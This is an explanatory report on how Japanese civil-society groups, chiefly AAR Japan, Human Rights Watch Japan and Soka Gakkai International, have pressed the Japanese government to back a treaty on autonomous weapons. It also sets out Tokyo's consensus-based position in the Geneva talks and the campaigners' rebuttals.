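# Japanese civil society in the Stop Killer Robots campaign and its demands on Tokyo

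## Which Japanese groups belong to the campaign, and what treaty do they want?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Association for Aid and Relief, Japan (AAR Japan), a humanitarian organisation in Tokyo, helped found it, and the Tokyo office of Human Rights Watch (HRW), an international human rights organisation, is also a member. They have lobbied the Japanese government since 2013 to support such a treaty, so far without success.

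An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a crew might launch a drone that circles over a stretch of coast for two hours and dives onto any air-defence radar whose signal matches a stored list. The crew chooses the coast, the duration and the list, but what the drone's sensor picks up determines which radar it strikes and when. Stop Killer Robots' policy brief *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) locates the whole problem in this gap between activation and attack. It adds that any system counts as an autonomous weapon if its users set it to work this way, so the term does not refer to a class of hardware, as "landmine" does.

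Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while the Japanese government and the diplomats in Geneva call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) recommended deleting "lethal" from the draft text under discussion in Geneva. The campaign's researchers also object to the word because it limits scrutiny to armed conflict, although police and border guards might use such weapons too.

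The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, including Japan. Its restrictions are in five protocols, which AAR Japan's *Attending the experts' meeting in Switzerland* (2014) lists as covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded ordnance. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become a sixth. But the parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that the other 127 support. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed LAWS under this rule since 2017. Its latest mandate, to agree on elements of an instrument, was due to end in 2026, and the campaign wanted the review conference that November to open treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to a possible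 way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, a negotiating conference follows.

### AAR Japan's lost seat

Representatives of seven organisations set up the campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, and it launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. The launch announcement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013), named a steering committee of five international and four national organisations. Mary Wareham of HRW, one of the international members, became the campaign's first coordinator. AAR Japan was the only one of the four national organisations from outside Europe and North America.

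The coalition had 51 member organisations in 24 countries by May 2014. At the end of 2025 it had 301 in 76 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. HRW gave up the coordinating role in March 2021, and the campaign is now an independent Swiss association with its secretariat in Geneva.

AAR Japan no longer sits on the campaign's steering committee, although older descriptions of it as part of the leadership still circulate. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024) shows that it had a seat in the year to March 2023. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) mentions a later change of governance but doesn't explain it. The new committee still had nine members, but a Nigerian youth foundation and a disarmament group based in Egypt and France had replaced AAR Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. AAR Japan stayed in the campaign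 as an ordinary member.

By October 2026 the committee had grown to twelve members, listed in Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. One of the additions is Soka Gakkai International (SGI), the international association of a Buddhist movement that began in Japan and has more than 12 million adherents worldwide. The campaign classifies SGI as an international organisation, so it does not appear under Japan.

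### Members and sympathisers

In late 2025, Stop Killer Robots listed three members under Japan: AAR Japan, Human Rights Watch Japan and the International Student Conference.

AAR Japan was founded in 1979 to help refugees from Indochina. Its work on arms began with landmines. As a member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, it helped persuade Japan to join the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and it later joined the equivalent coalition against cluster munitions. Yukie Osa, then its president, and Natsuki Matsumoto, of its Tokyo office, carried out its early work on killer robots. Both went to Geneva in May 2014, where Osa spoke for the organization. Matsumoto also attended the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015 (AAR Japan, *Accelerate International Deliberations to Ban Killer Robots*, 2015) and its review conference in December 2016 (AAR Japan, 2017).

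Human Rights Watch Japan, another campaign member, is the national office of a large international organisation. Its director is Kanae Doi, a lawyer. HRW's weapons specialists, including Wareham and Bonnie Docherty, work in a separate arms division. Docherty also teaches at Harvard Law School, and her report *Losing Humanity* came out in November 2012, between the campaign's founding and its launch. The arms division supplies the research and the treaty language, and Doi's office makes the case in Japan alongside AAR Japan. In *Report on Japan visit by Campaign to Stop Killer Robots coordinator*, Wareham (2016) recalls that HRW and AAR Japan had worked together on the landmine ban twenty years before. AAR Japan also hosted Wareham's visit.

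The membership list gives only the International Student Conference's name, and the campaign's annual reports for 2022 to 2025 include no activities under that name. This is too little evidence to count it as a third active group.

SGI has been a member since 2018 and has lately been the most vocal of the four. Its long July 2026 statement, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, urges governments to start treaty negotiations and asks "above all" for a ban on systems that select and attack people.

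Some other Japanese organisations share the cause but are not listed under Japan. Amnesty International Japan is the closest to being a member, since its parent body sits on the steering committee and its own website carried Amnesty International's *UN* (2018), which calls for new law to ban fully autonomous weapons. Peace Boat, which runs educational voyages from Japan, and the Japan Campaign to Ban Landmines are better described as sympathisers. The list of three Japanese members may be incomplete.

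### From a total ban to a ban with rules

In April 2013 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty and national laws. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and one of the campaign's spokespersons, described these weapons as computer-directed systems that, once launched, can identify and attack targets without further human involvement. Taken literally, his description includes the radar-hunting drone.

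The wording then shifted towards human control. Human Rights Watch's *Japan* (2019) urged a treaty "to require meaningful human control over the use of force" and described this as effectively a ban on weapons that lack such control. Docherty, in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, a chapter based on a February 2020 talk in Rio de Janeiro, likewise proposed both a duty to keep control and a ban on weapons that operate without it. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024), which covers the year to March 2022, broadens the aim to a treaty against systems that lack meaningful human control and also those that would target humans.

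Under the campaign's standard of meaningful human control, a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. According to the 2025 brief from Stop Killer Robots, this means operators must understand the system and how it interacts with its surroundings. They must also limit where it works, for how long and against what type of target, tightly enough that it does what they lawfully intend. A person who presses a start button and knows little else does not meet the standard.

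The present demand, in Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, has these parts:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control. Examples are systems whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, and systems whose mission could change partway through without human approval.
- A ban on autonomous weapons that use sensors to target people, even when a human has control.
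- Rules on the design, development and use of all other autonomous weapons, so that users understand both the weapon and the place where they use it.

Human Rights Watch uses the same formula.

The treaty would permit the drone if its crew know how it recognises a radar, know what else is on that coast, and limit it to a small area and a short time. The drone would become illegal if it had no time limit or if its software could widen the search area by itself. It would also be illegal if it were set to look for people, however closely it was supervised. Some older systems could remain legal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* acknowledges that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, within limits on their type, duration and area of operation, and a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles seems a clear case for regulation rather than a ban. The treaty would not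 cover a drone whose pilot orders each strike, or software that only recommends targets to an officer, because a human still gives the command to use force. The campaign widened its work in 2025 to cover such software, but its main objective is still a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The ban on targeting people depends on what triggers a weapon rather than on whom it kills. The 2025 brief from Stop Killer Robots defines anti-personnel systems as those that fire when their sensors detect signs of a human being, whether that is anyone at all, one chosen individual or members of some group. A weapon that recognises tanks would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, though every tank has a crew. The campaign's moral objection is to machines that reduce people to data points, and it is not obvious that this objection covers people the machine never detects. The International Committee of the Red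 Cross (ICRC) makes a legal argument that does not depend on dignity. It finds it "difficult to envisage" combat in which anti-personnel systems would not seriously risk breaking the laws of war, because civilians, the wounded and the surrendering may be anywhere.

Whether the campaign has retreated since 2013 depends on what "fully autonomous" meant. The campaign now sometimes uses the phrase for systems that do not allow meaningful human control. On that reading, it still wants the whole original ban and has added the ban on targeting people. On Sharkey's more literal reading, the campaign has given up on outlawing weapons like the radar-hunting drone. The 2013 announcement was vague enough to support either reading. The campaign certainly had to drop the word "pre-emptive", because by August 2026 it was reporting autonomous weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine.

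According to the same briefing, 130 countries favour a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. These countries do not necessarily support the campaign's full programme. The Geneva draft had elements of a rule on human control, but states had not taken up the prohibition on anti-personnel systems, and the campaign was asking them to add it once negotiations began.

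### The comparison with the atomic bomb

AAR Japan has argued from the start that killer robots are a humanitarian matter and not merely a political or military one (AAR Japan, *Evening Forum*, 2016). Its most distinctive argument, and a specifically Japanese one, is that the challenge of killer robots is "no different from that of atomic bombs". AAR Japan made this claim in the heading of its account of a speech by Osa, who argued for restrictions before representatives of 87 governments at the first CCW meeting on the subject.

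Stop Killer Robots' *Prevent another Hiroshima or Nagasaki* relays a statement from August 2015, the 70th anniversary of the atomic bombings. The bombs killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 70,000 in Nagasaki, most of them civilians, and the world has lived with nuclear weapons ever since. No one stopped the development of those weapons, but according to the statement there was still time to stop killer robots. AAR Japan had joined the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions only after armies had used both widely, and it expected a ban on killer robots to become harder once countries had invested in the technology.

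Its other arguments were about the weapons themselves. A machine could not reliably tell a civilian from a combatant, or a surrendering soldier from one about to fire. Nobody could say who would be responsible for a wrongful death. Leaders might also start wars more readily if they could fight them more cheaply and with less danger to their own troops.

The argument about timing was sound in 2015, arguably more so than the analogy used to make it. Governments built the atomic bomb in secret, so no relief organisation could have lobbied against it, whereas diplomats were openly discussing killer robots before most of the weapons existed. That opportunity has largely passed because autonomous weapons are already in use, and the campaign is now closer to the position AAR Japan was in when it campaigned against landmines.

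The comparison with the atomic bomb is weaker on why the weapons are wrong. Most of AAR Japan's objections to autonomous weapons concern missing human judgment, but people chose Hiroshima as the target and a crew released the bomb, so a rule requiring human control would not have prevented the bombing. The atomic bomb is horrific because of what it does to a city, whoever gives the order, while an autonomous weapon may carry a small charge and still be objectionable because of how it finds its victim. The comparison also no longer fits the whole treaty. In its statement, AAR Japan looks to the prohibition of nuclear weapons and the destruction of all stocks. This parallel was consistent in 2015, when AAR Japan wanted a comprehensive ban on autonomous weapons, but the campaign would now let armies keep some of them under rules, so it fits only the systems that the treaty would prohibit.

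SGI's own version avoids some of this. In 2014 its president, Daisaku Ikeda, said that possessing robotic weapons, like possessing nuclear weapons, rests on a cold logic of annihilating assumed enemies. SGI's *Disarmament* says that both are built on "the radical negation of others". This claim is about the attitude behind a weapon, so it does not depend on robotic weapons killing as many people as nuclear ones. It suits the systems that SGI most wants to ban, those that hunt people, but has little bearing on a drone that hunts radars. Ikeda also said that robotic weapons do not distinguish between civilians and combatants. That is partly an empirical matter, and SGI acknowledges that reluctant states expect greater precision to spare civilians. It replies by asking whether those states would accept the weapons if an enemy used them against their own people. This is a fair challenge, but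 it leaves open whether the weapons would kill fewer bystanders.

AAR Japan's appeal to Tokyo can withstand most of these objections. According to the 2015 statement, a country with Japan's past has a duty to help stop another inhumane weapon. That argument requires only that autonomous weapons be inhumane, even if they are nothing like an atomic bomb.

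## How have they pressed the government and the public?

The campaign's work in Japan has consisted mostly of arranging meetings and events, such as those that bring visiting experts together with officials or put officials before a paying audience. Campaigners met officials of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MoFA), or the foreign minister, in late 2013, March 2016, September 2019 and January 2021. No account of these meetings records a promise to support a treaty.

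### Asaro in Tokyo, Matsumoto in Geneva

AAR Japan's outreach in Tokyo began with a visit by Peter Asaro in November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch. Asaro taught at the New School in New York and had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the groups that set up the campaign. He put his concerns to the director of MoFA's arms control and disarmament division, according to *Growing chorus of experts is raising ethical questions*, a notice from Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre with which he was affiliated. He also discussed the meeting and the proposed ban on the evening news of NHK, the public broadcaster, according to another Stanford CIS notice. Neither notice gives the director's reply.

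Asaro later said he was troubled that the Japanese government had reinterpreted the constitution to allow collective self-defence and had lifted a decades-old ban on arms exports. He argued that if Japanese firms could sell automated weapons abroad, the country might come to see the weapons' economic potential differently. His point applies to every assurance that campaigners later collected in Tokyo, because those assurances described current policy, which had just changed.

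AAR Japan also took its case to Geneva, where Natsuki Matsumoto attended the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015. At the meeting, 37 countries raised killer robots in their statements. Some delegates asked whether they needed to debate weapons that did not yet exist. AAR Japan answered with the example of blinding lasers, which the CCW's fourth protocol had banned pre-emptively on humanitarian grounds. The governments agreed to continue the talks the following year.

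AAR Japan was one of seven non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that addressed the review conference in December 2016 and asked for faster talks and an immediate ban. The governments set up the GGE, with ten days of formal meetings in 2017 instead of one informal week a year. AAR Japan welcomed this partly because NGOs could attend. It is impossible to say how much AAR Japan contributed to the decision, because 50 of the 60 countries that spoke on the first day raised the subject and most of those already favoured a GGE.

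The campaign also wanted support from Japanese scientists. In July 2015, some 3,000 researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence signed an open letter calling for a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots singled out one signatory from Japan, Yoshihiko Nakamura, a professor of mechano-informatics at the University of Tokyo, and added that "there should be more".

### Two days in March 2016

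Mary Wareham's visit in March 2016 is the best documented of these efforts because she wrote a report on it. On 24 March she and her hosts from AAR Japan went to the Diet, Japan's parliament, to see Taku Otsuka, a lawmaker of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party responsible for defence issues. The next evening she spoke at a public forum. She also briefed a small meeting of HRW's Tokyo committee and gave an interview to TV Asahi, a commercial channel.

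Otsuka told her that robots fitted Japan's defence choices, mentioning unmanned fighter aircraft and the machines that had helped people at Fukushima, the site of the 2011 nuclear accident. But he said fully autonomous weapons did not suit the country's "unique, purely defensive policy", which prevents it from using offensive weapons. He was worried about military research in China. He also recommended that the campaign look at the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, presumably as an example of governments acting early to restrict weapons in a new domain.

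AAR Japan held the forum, called "Future in which Robots Kill Humans", at the Bunkyo Civic Center under MoFA's auspices. Tickets cost 1,000 yen, and about 80 people came to the 100-seat lecture room. Wareham writes that they included people from Human Rights Now (a Tokyo human rights group), Peace Boat, the Japan Federation of Bar Associations and the Japan Campaign to Ban Landmines. Much of the audience probably already thought the subject mattered.

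Shoichi Nagayoshi, senior deputy director of MoFA's conventional arms division, spoke after Wareham, in a personal capacity. He said that because LAWS did not exist yet, states had no common understanding of what they were discussing. Some had in mind armed drones supervised by a human, while others had in mind fully autonomous weapons. He wanted more time for substantive talks on a definition, and thought "meaningful human control", the campaign's own standard, was among the ideas that could help produce one.

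When someone asked about Japan's own policy, he repeated the government's position that it had no plan to develop fully autonomous weapons "which may be capable of committing murder". He added that Japan, as a country advanced in robotics and artificial intelligence, needed to keep those technologies available for peaceful purposes.

A small campaign can rarely expect better access than this, and it was worth having. Campaigners learned that the responsible division saw the definition as the obstacle, and could prepare for that. They heard an official treat their central concept as useful. They also got the "no plan" line repeated before an audience, which makes it a little more awkward to abandon.

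But nobody had committed Japan to anything. Nagayoshi was speaking for himself, and a deputy director does not set policy. "No plan to develop" describes an intention at the time, which a government can change without breaking its word. A government can also have no such plans and still decline to negotiate a treaty, which was Japan's position. The ministry's auspices show that it was willing to lend its name to a public discussion, but it would be rash to infer more.

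Otsuka's answer is more puzzling. If fully autonomous weapons do not suit Japan's defence policy, Japan would seem to give up little under a treaty against them, so one might expect him to favour it, but Wareham does not report that he did. His worry about China is a reason both to want a treaty that binds China and to keep Japan's options open in case China stays out.

Someone put a version of this to Wareham during the visit, arguing that if China and South Korea were developing such weapons, Japan could not treat the issue as irrelevant to it. Others asked whether the campaign wanted to ban artificial intelligence itself, whether self-defence could justify killer robots, and whether it was contradictory for Pakistan, a nuclear power, to lead the call for a ban. Wareham lists the questions but not her answers. Her list does not include the comparison with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which is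 prominent in AAR Japan's own statements.

### A meeting with the foreign minister

Activity picked up again in 2019 with an open symposium on regulating LAWS, held in Tokyo on 19 February. In a recorded greeting, *Video Message to the Open Symposium*, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu (2019), recalled that the UN Secretary-General wanted a ban, and said she hoped that states and "coalitions such as this one" would build on the previous year's progress in Geneva. Her wording suggests that a campaigning coalition was involved in the event, though she does not name the organiser.

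A month later the foreign minister, Taro Kono, said that arms equipped with artificial intelligence "could be effective and efficient" for the security of a country such as Japan. *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, quoted him in an editorial supporting a ban, published in English by Japan Press Weekly as *Japan should move toward international ban on AI weapons* (2019). Arms that use AI are not necessarily autonomous, so Kono had not contradicted the "no plan" line, but he was not an obvious ally for the campaign.

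Wareham met Kono on 6 September 2019, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), the campaign's own record of that autumn, which she co-wrote. *Japan under pressure to join campaign against killer robots* (2019), an article by the German broadcaster DW, is the only source for a second meeting, with the defence minister, Takeshi Iwaya. The campaign's record does not mention him. Nor does the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan's notice of her press conference, which says she was coming to Tokyo for a symposium and "to meet with the Japanese government". A campaigner who had met two ministers would normally report both, but the campaign's record covers the whole visit in one sentence, so the omission does not prove DW wrong.

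In a Human Rights Watch (2019) release dated the day of the meeting, she publicly asked Japan to join like-minded countries in opening treaty negotiations. Kono's answer is not on record. DW noted that the government had issued no statement, though only four days had passed. The day after DW's article, a cabinet reshuffle moved Kono to the defence ministry, where he replaced Iwaya, so the campaign's highest contact no longer ran the ministry that handles the Geneva talks.

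Wareham and Kantack reprint a list of country positions, dated 25 October, that suggests why the trip to Tokyo was worthwhile. Japan was not among the 30 countries that wanted a ban, but the list also does not name it among the opponents of new international law, which include the United States, Russia and South Korea. In its own release, however, HRW said without qualification that Japan did not support negotiating a treaty.

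During her visit, Wareham also joined a public panel on 7 September, at a University of Tokyo symposium for the 70th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. The programme, University of Tokyo's *Symposium on Contemporary Challenges of International Humanitarian Law*, lists MoFA as a sponsor and includes her on the panel with Nakamura, the signatory of 2015, an ICRC legal adviser, and Hideo Tomikawa of the Defence Ministry's research institute. Their subject was how people could keep control of an autonomous weapon at each stage of its use, a more technical question than whether to ban it.

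Twelve days later, the public could attend a 60-seat debriefing in Tokyo, held in Japanese, on that summer's Geneva talks. The Arms and Civil Society Research Forum's *Joint Debriefing Session on the CCW-LAWS GGE and the ATT-CSP5* (2019) announced it together with a report on the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers the export of conventional weapons.

By then HRW was the more visible of the two main groups. AAR Japan was still on the campaign's steering committee, but it was not among the thirteen organisations in the campaign's delegation to Geneva that November.

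### Students at the ministry

The International Student Conference, the campaign's third listed member in Japan, held an online Global Youth Conference on Fully Autonomous Weapons on 12 December 2020. It had 20 young speakers from six continents and more than 155 participants. Human Rights Watch's Japan director and a Ministry of Foreign Affairs official also took part.

Aline Sauvegrain Tanabe spoke for Japan from HRW's Tokyo office. In *Keeping Youth in the Loop on "Killer Robots"*, she recalls asking the government to support a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and to host an international conference to which civil society, the ICRC and youth organisations would be invited. The conference was the easier request to grant, since a government can host one without endorsing what its guests want.

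On 7 January 2021 she and four of the organisers met an official who oversaw LAWS at MoFA for half an hour and handed him their proposal. She writes that she hoped it would lead to "decisive action" and does not mention a reply. Japan's position, as she summarises it, had changed little. The government had "no plans" to acquire fully autonomous weapons, much as Nagayoshi had said five years earlier, and stressed the need for meaningful human control.

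Between the conference and the visit to MoFA, Kanae Doi of HRW argued for a ban at an online symposium on LAWS. The Toda Peace Institute held the event on 19 December 2020, with HRW among the cooperating bodies. About 100 people joined, including government officials. The keynote speaker was Nobushige Takamizawa, who until recently had been Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-backed negotiating forum in Geneva.

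According to Toda Peace Institute's *Examining Norms and Regulations for Emerging-Technology Weapons* (2021), Takamizawa went through the topics the government had been working on, starting with the definition. Doi set out the elements of a treaty from a report that HRW and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic had published two months earlier. So by then the campaign was bringing treaty language to the discussion, while the government's side was still defining terms. The programme, Toda Peace Institute's *先端技術兵器の規制を考える* (2020) ("Considering the regulation of advanced-technology weapons"), also raised a worry close to Nagayoshi's, that rules on military technology might hamper its civilian uses.

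### What the Japanese public thinks

That December the campaign had the polling company Ipsos ask nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch published the results in February 2021. Overall, 62% opposed using such weapons in war, 21% supported it and 17% did not know. In Japan, 59% opposed it.

That puts Japan level with Argentina, Italy and the Netherlands, and behind 17 other countries. The figure was 65% in South Korea and 53% in China. With 500 to 1,000 respondents in each country, a national figure can easily be off by three or four points, so Japan's result is hardly different from the overall one. The experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, on which AAR Japan's appeal relies, does not seem to have made the Japanese unusually hostile to these weapons.

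The survey supports the campaign's claim that most people dislike the idea of killer robots. Ipsos described weapons that would independently select and attack targets "without human intervention", distinguished them from present-day drones, and asked how people felt about the use of such weapons in war. It did not ask whether respondents wanted their government to join a treaty, or whether they would feel the same if a neighbouring country had these weapons, which was Otsuka's worry. A Japanese respondent could therefore oppose killer robots and still be satisfied with a government that has no plans to build any.

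Opinion had changed little since December 2018, when a similar Ipsos survey of 26 countries found 61% opposed. Across all countries in the 2020 survey, opposition was weaker among people aged 18 to 35 (54%) than among those aged 50 to 64 (68%), which makes the students' conference more relevant. Among opponents, two thirds objected that machines should not be allowed to kill people, and 42% feared technical failures. The figures are six years old and predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are a poor guide to what the Japanese think today.

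### Since 2021

Two recent pieces of work by Japanese organisations clearly concern autonomous weapons, but neither is a meeting in Japan. One is SGI's July 2026 appeal for treaty negotiations. The other is *Humanitarian Disarmament Forum 2025* (2025), an account by the Tokyo group Human Rights Now of a gathering of campaigners in New York. Participants wanted to shift the effort towards the UN General Assembly, where states can vote and a single government cannot block a treaty. Human Rights Now relayed the campaign's demands in full, but in English and without a specific request to the Japanese government.

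HRW's autumn 2026 symposium is for a Japanese audience but on a related subject, drone warfare. The announcement, Human Rights Watch's *国際武力紛争におけるドローン戦争* (2026) ("Drone warfare in international armed conflict"), concerns the spread of short-range drones, the harm they do to civilians and the worldwide race to develop them. Its title and summary do not mention autonomy. The treaty that the campaign wants would not cover piloted drones, so the symposium counts as work on drones in general. It may still have helped the campaign, since people who have heard how piloted drones harm civilians will readily ask about drones that operate without a pilot.

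These accounts mention no petitions, letters to ministers or school talks about autonomous weapons, and no meeting at the Diet after the one with Otsuka. But each account describes a single event, and lobbyists don't usually publish records of their meetings, so these omissions are not evidence that such work never happened or that it stopped.

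## Why has Tokyo not backed a treaty, and how do campaigners answer?

The Japanese government wants rules on autonomous weapons that the major military powers will accept, and it thinks only consensus in the CCW can produce them. It seems to prefer non-binding rules that these powers accept to a treaty that they ignore. Campaigners answer that consensus gives these powers a veto, and that Japan should pursue a treaty with the states that are willing.

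Mary Wareham put the demand most directly in the September 2019 release from Human Rights Watch, saying Japan should give up its "back-seat role" in the Geneva talks, join like-minded states and help negotiate a treaty. She complained that the government kept endorsing human control over the use of force but did nothing to turn the principle into law. The principle needed active supporters because, weeks earlier, Russia and the United States had repeatedly objected to any mention of "human control" in the report of a Geneva session.

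The "back-seat" part of the charge is now dated. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the campaign's monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, lists Japan among the 26 countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March 2026 session. But Japan's diplomats still do not ask for a treaty.

### What the government has told the UN

Japan's fullest statement is a paper it sent to the UN in May 2024, after the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2025) summarised it in *自律型致死兵器システム（LAWS）に関する国際的な議論の現状* ("The current state of international discussions on LAWS"). The government said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. It said the world should not accept anyone developing or using such weapons, or weapons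 that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war.

For other autonomous weapons, Japan wanted commanders to understand the system and use it within a responsible human chain of command, and people to be held accountable for what it does. In the paper, Japan also favoured national legal reviews of new weapons, measures against bias, and monitoring of systems that change as they learn.

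Much of this could be written into the treaty that campaigners want, and the disagreement is mainly about legal form. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons"), from the small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that Japan's submission called for "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. Consistent with that account, the delegation's own summary stresses consensus among the major states and does not ask for a treaty.

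In 2019 HRW noted that Japan often used the campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control". The 2024 summary instead refers to an "appropriate level" of human judgment, which is close to the wording of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. The difference may only be a matter of drafting, but "appropriate" leaves each government more room to decide how much judgment is enough.

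Since 2022 Japan has submitted papers to the GGE jointly with a group that includes the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, South Korea and Poland. The group's 2023 paper set out draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. Japan is therefore a co-author of the main alternative to the campaign's programme, which makes it harder to describe as undecided.

The government has kept the same position in its later statements. In its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, it promised to spare no effort in forming "effective rules" before the 2026 review conference, but did not say what legal status they should have. At a preparatory meeting on 7 September 2026, Tomiko Ichikawa, the ambassador who leads the delegation, praised the GGE's progress and called for continued discussion towards "rules that can command consensus" (*Statement delivered by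 Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026). She did not mention treaty negotiations or a legally binding instrument.

### Rules that the major powers accept

Ichikawa's main reason for staying in the CCW was that its 128 parties include the "major players". The concern is that if Japan's neighbours China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of a treaty, it would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. 日本時事新聞 defends the government's position on this ground. The CCW does not fully solve the problem, since North Korea is not a party.

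Most of the replies come from the wider campaign. Stop Killer Robots has pointed to the CCW's majority procedure for calling a negotiating conference. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are more than half the parties, though a state that favours negotiations by consensus has not necessarily agreed to outvote the United States. The Japanese group Human Rights Now relayed campaigners' wish to move the effort to the General Assembly, but it did not address the government's point about absent powers.

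Japan's argument conflates agreeing to a text with joining the resulting protocol. Consensus means that no party objects to the text, but parties can still decline to join. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which both campaigners and governments treat as a success, had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that accepted it. Consensus may improve the chances that the major powers join, but it also lets them insist on weak obligations.

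Early in 2026 Yohei Onishi, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, addressed the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. He urged governments to start negotiating a treaty to stop production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, and to end the stalemate "without further delay" (Onishi, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Mr. ONISHI Yohei*). Diplomats agreed on a mandate for those negotiations in 1995. On LAWS he asked only for the discussions to advance. So Tokyo has no general objection to legally binding arms control, and for some thirty years consensus has held up a treaty it wants.

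Waiting for the major powers to join a treaty also has a drawback, which Japan does not mention in its statements on LAWS. Still, none of this shows that a treaty without those powers would work.

### Weapons that Japan may want

Tokyo's second reason is that rules must balance humanitarian concerns against security. In the November 2025 working paper, Japan described an "extremely severe security environment" that made this balance more important. On the security side, the delegation wrote in its summary that autonomous weapons with human involvement could reduce human error and do the same work with fewer people. Needing fewer people is a serious attraction for Japan, which has an ageing population and too few military recruits.

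Japanese groups have answered this argument themselves. AAR Japan warned early on that such savings would make wars easier to start. SGI returned to the point in its July 2026 statement, excerpted in World Tribune's *SGI calls for early regulation of autonomous weapons* (2026). The statement said that current wars are speeding up the development of weapons with AI, and that this trend could significantly lower the threshold for using force. Campaigners can make this case in the government's own terms, because a region where states use force more readily is more dangerous for Japan too. But Japan cannot raise the threshold alone. If China builds such weapons anyway, Japanese restraint may have no effect on it, and the government could argue that weakness invites attack.

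Human Rights Watch replied more broadly just before the review conference, warning in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed to fast-moving military technology. The wider campaign can also say that its proposed treaty already strikes a balance, since it would permit many autonomous weapons under rules. The argument that these weapons save manpower is therefore much weaker against the present demand than against the total ban sought in 2013.

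Tokyo's objection still has some force against the ban on targeting people. Suppose Japan wanted a drone that searches a remote island for enemy troops coming ashore. Under the test in Japan's 2024 submission, the drone could be acceptable if a commander understood it, set suitable limits and took responsibility for its use. The campaign's treaty would ban it however well the commander controlled it. Japan's papers do not discuss such a case, but the two positions differ in substance here, and changing the legal form would not remove the difference.

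### Definitions and civilian robots

In 2016 a Foreign Ministry official told the campaign's Tokyo forum that states did not yet agree on what they were discussing. That objection was fair at the time but has since lost most of its force.

By December 2025 the GGE had provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). Japan had described such systems in almost the same way in May 2024. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, in the United Nations (2026) transcript of the preparatory meeting. AFP called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

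The final version excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses its specific target and timing. The radar-hunting drone seems to fall within the definition, because its crew chooses neither.

AAR Japan, citing the example of blinding lasers, and Kanae Doi of Human Rights Watch, who proposed elements of a treaty in 2020, both argued for a treaty without waiting for a definition of autonomous weapons. A definition has since proved possible, which supports their position at least on that point.

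Ichikawa still wanted to "further our common understanding of LAWS" three days after the GGE had adopted its text, and there is more to understand. The ICRC pointed out that the group had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on which weapons to prohibit or restrict. The parties now roughly understand the subject but disagree about what to do. Governments normally settle such disagreements by negotiating, so this one is an odd reason to delay negotiations.

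The worry about civilian robotics seems to have faded from the government's case. The same official raised it in 2016, but it does not appear in the summary of the 2024 submission, the 2025 working paper or Ichikawa's statement. The wider campaign replies that its treaty would regulate how people use a weapon and leave the underlying technology alone. The laser protocol is again a useful comparison, since surgeons and manufacturers still use lasers. Human Rights Watch also noted in 2019 that Google had pledged not to develop AI for weapons. Google dropped the pledge in 2025, so if anything the example now weakens the campaign's reply.

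### The landmine precedent

Wareham's best evidence that Japan could act without the major powers was that it had already done so by supporting the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. She said Japan had learned from this the value of an "independent and principled position".

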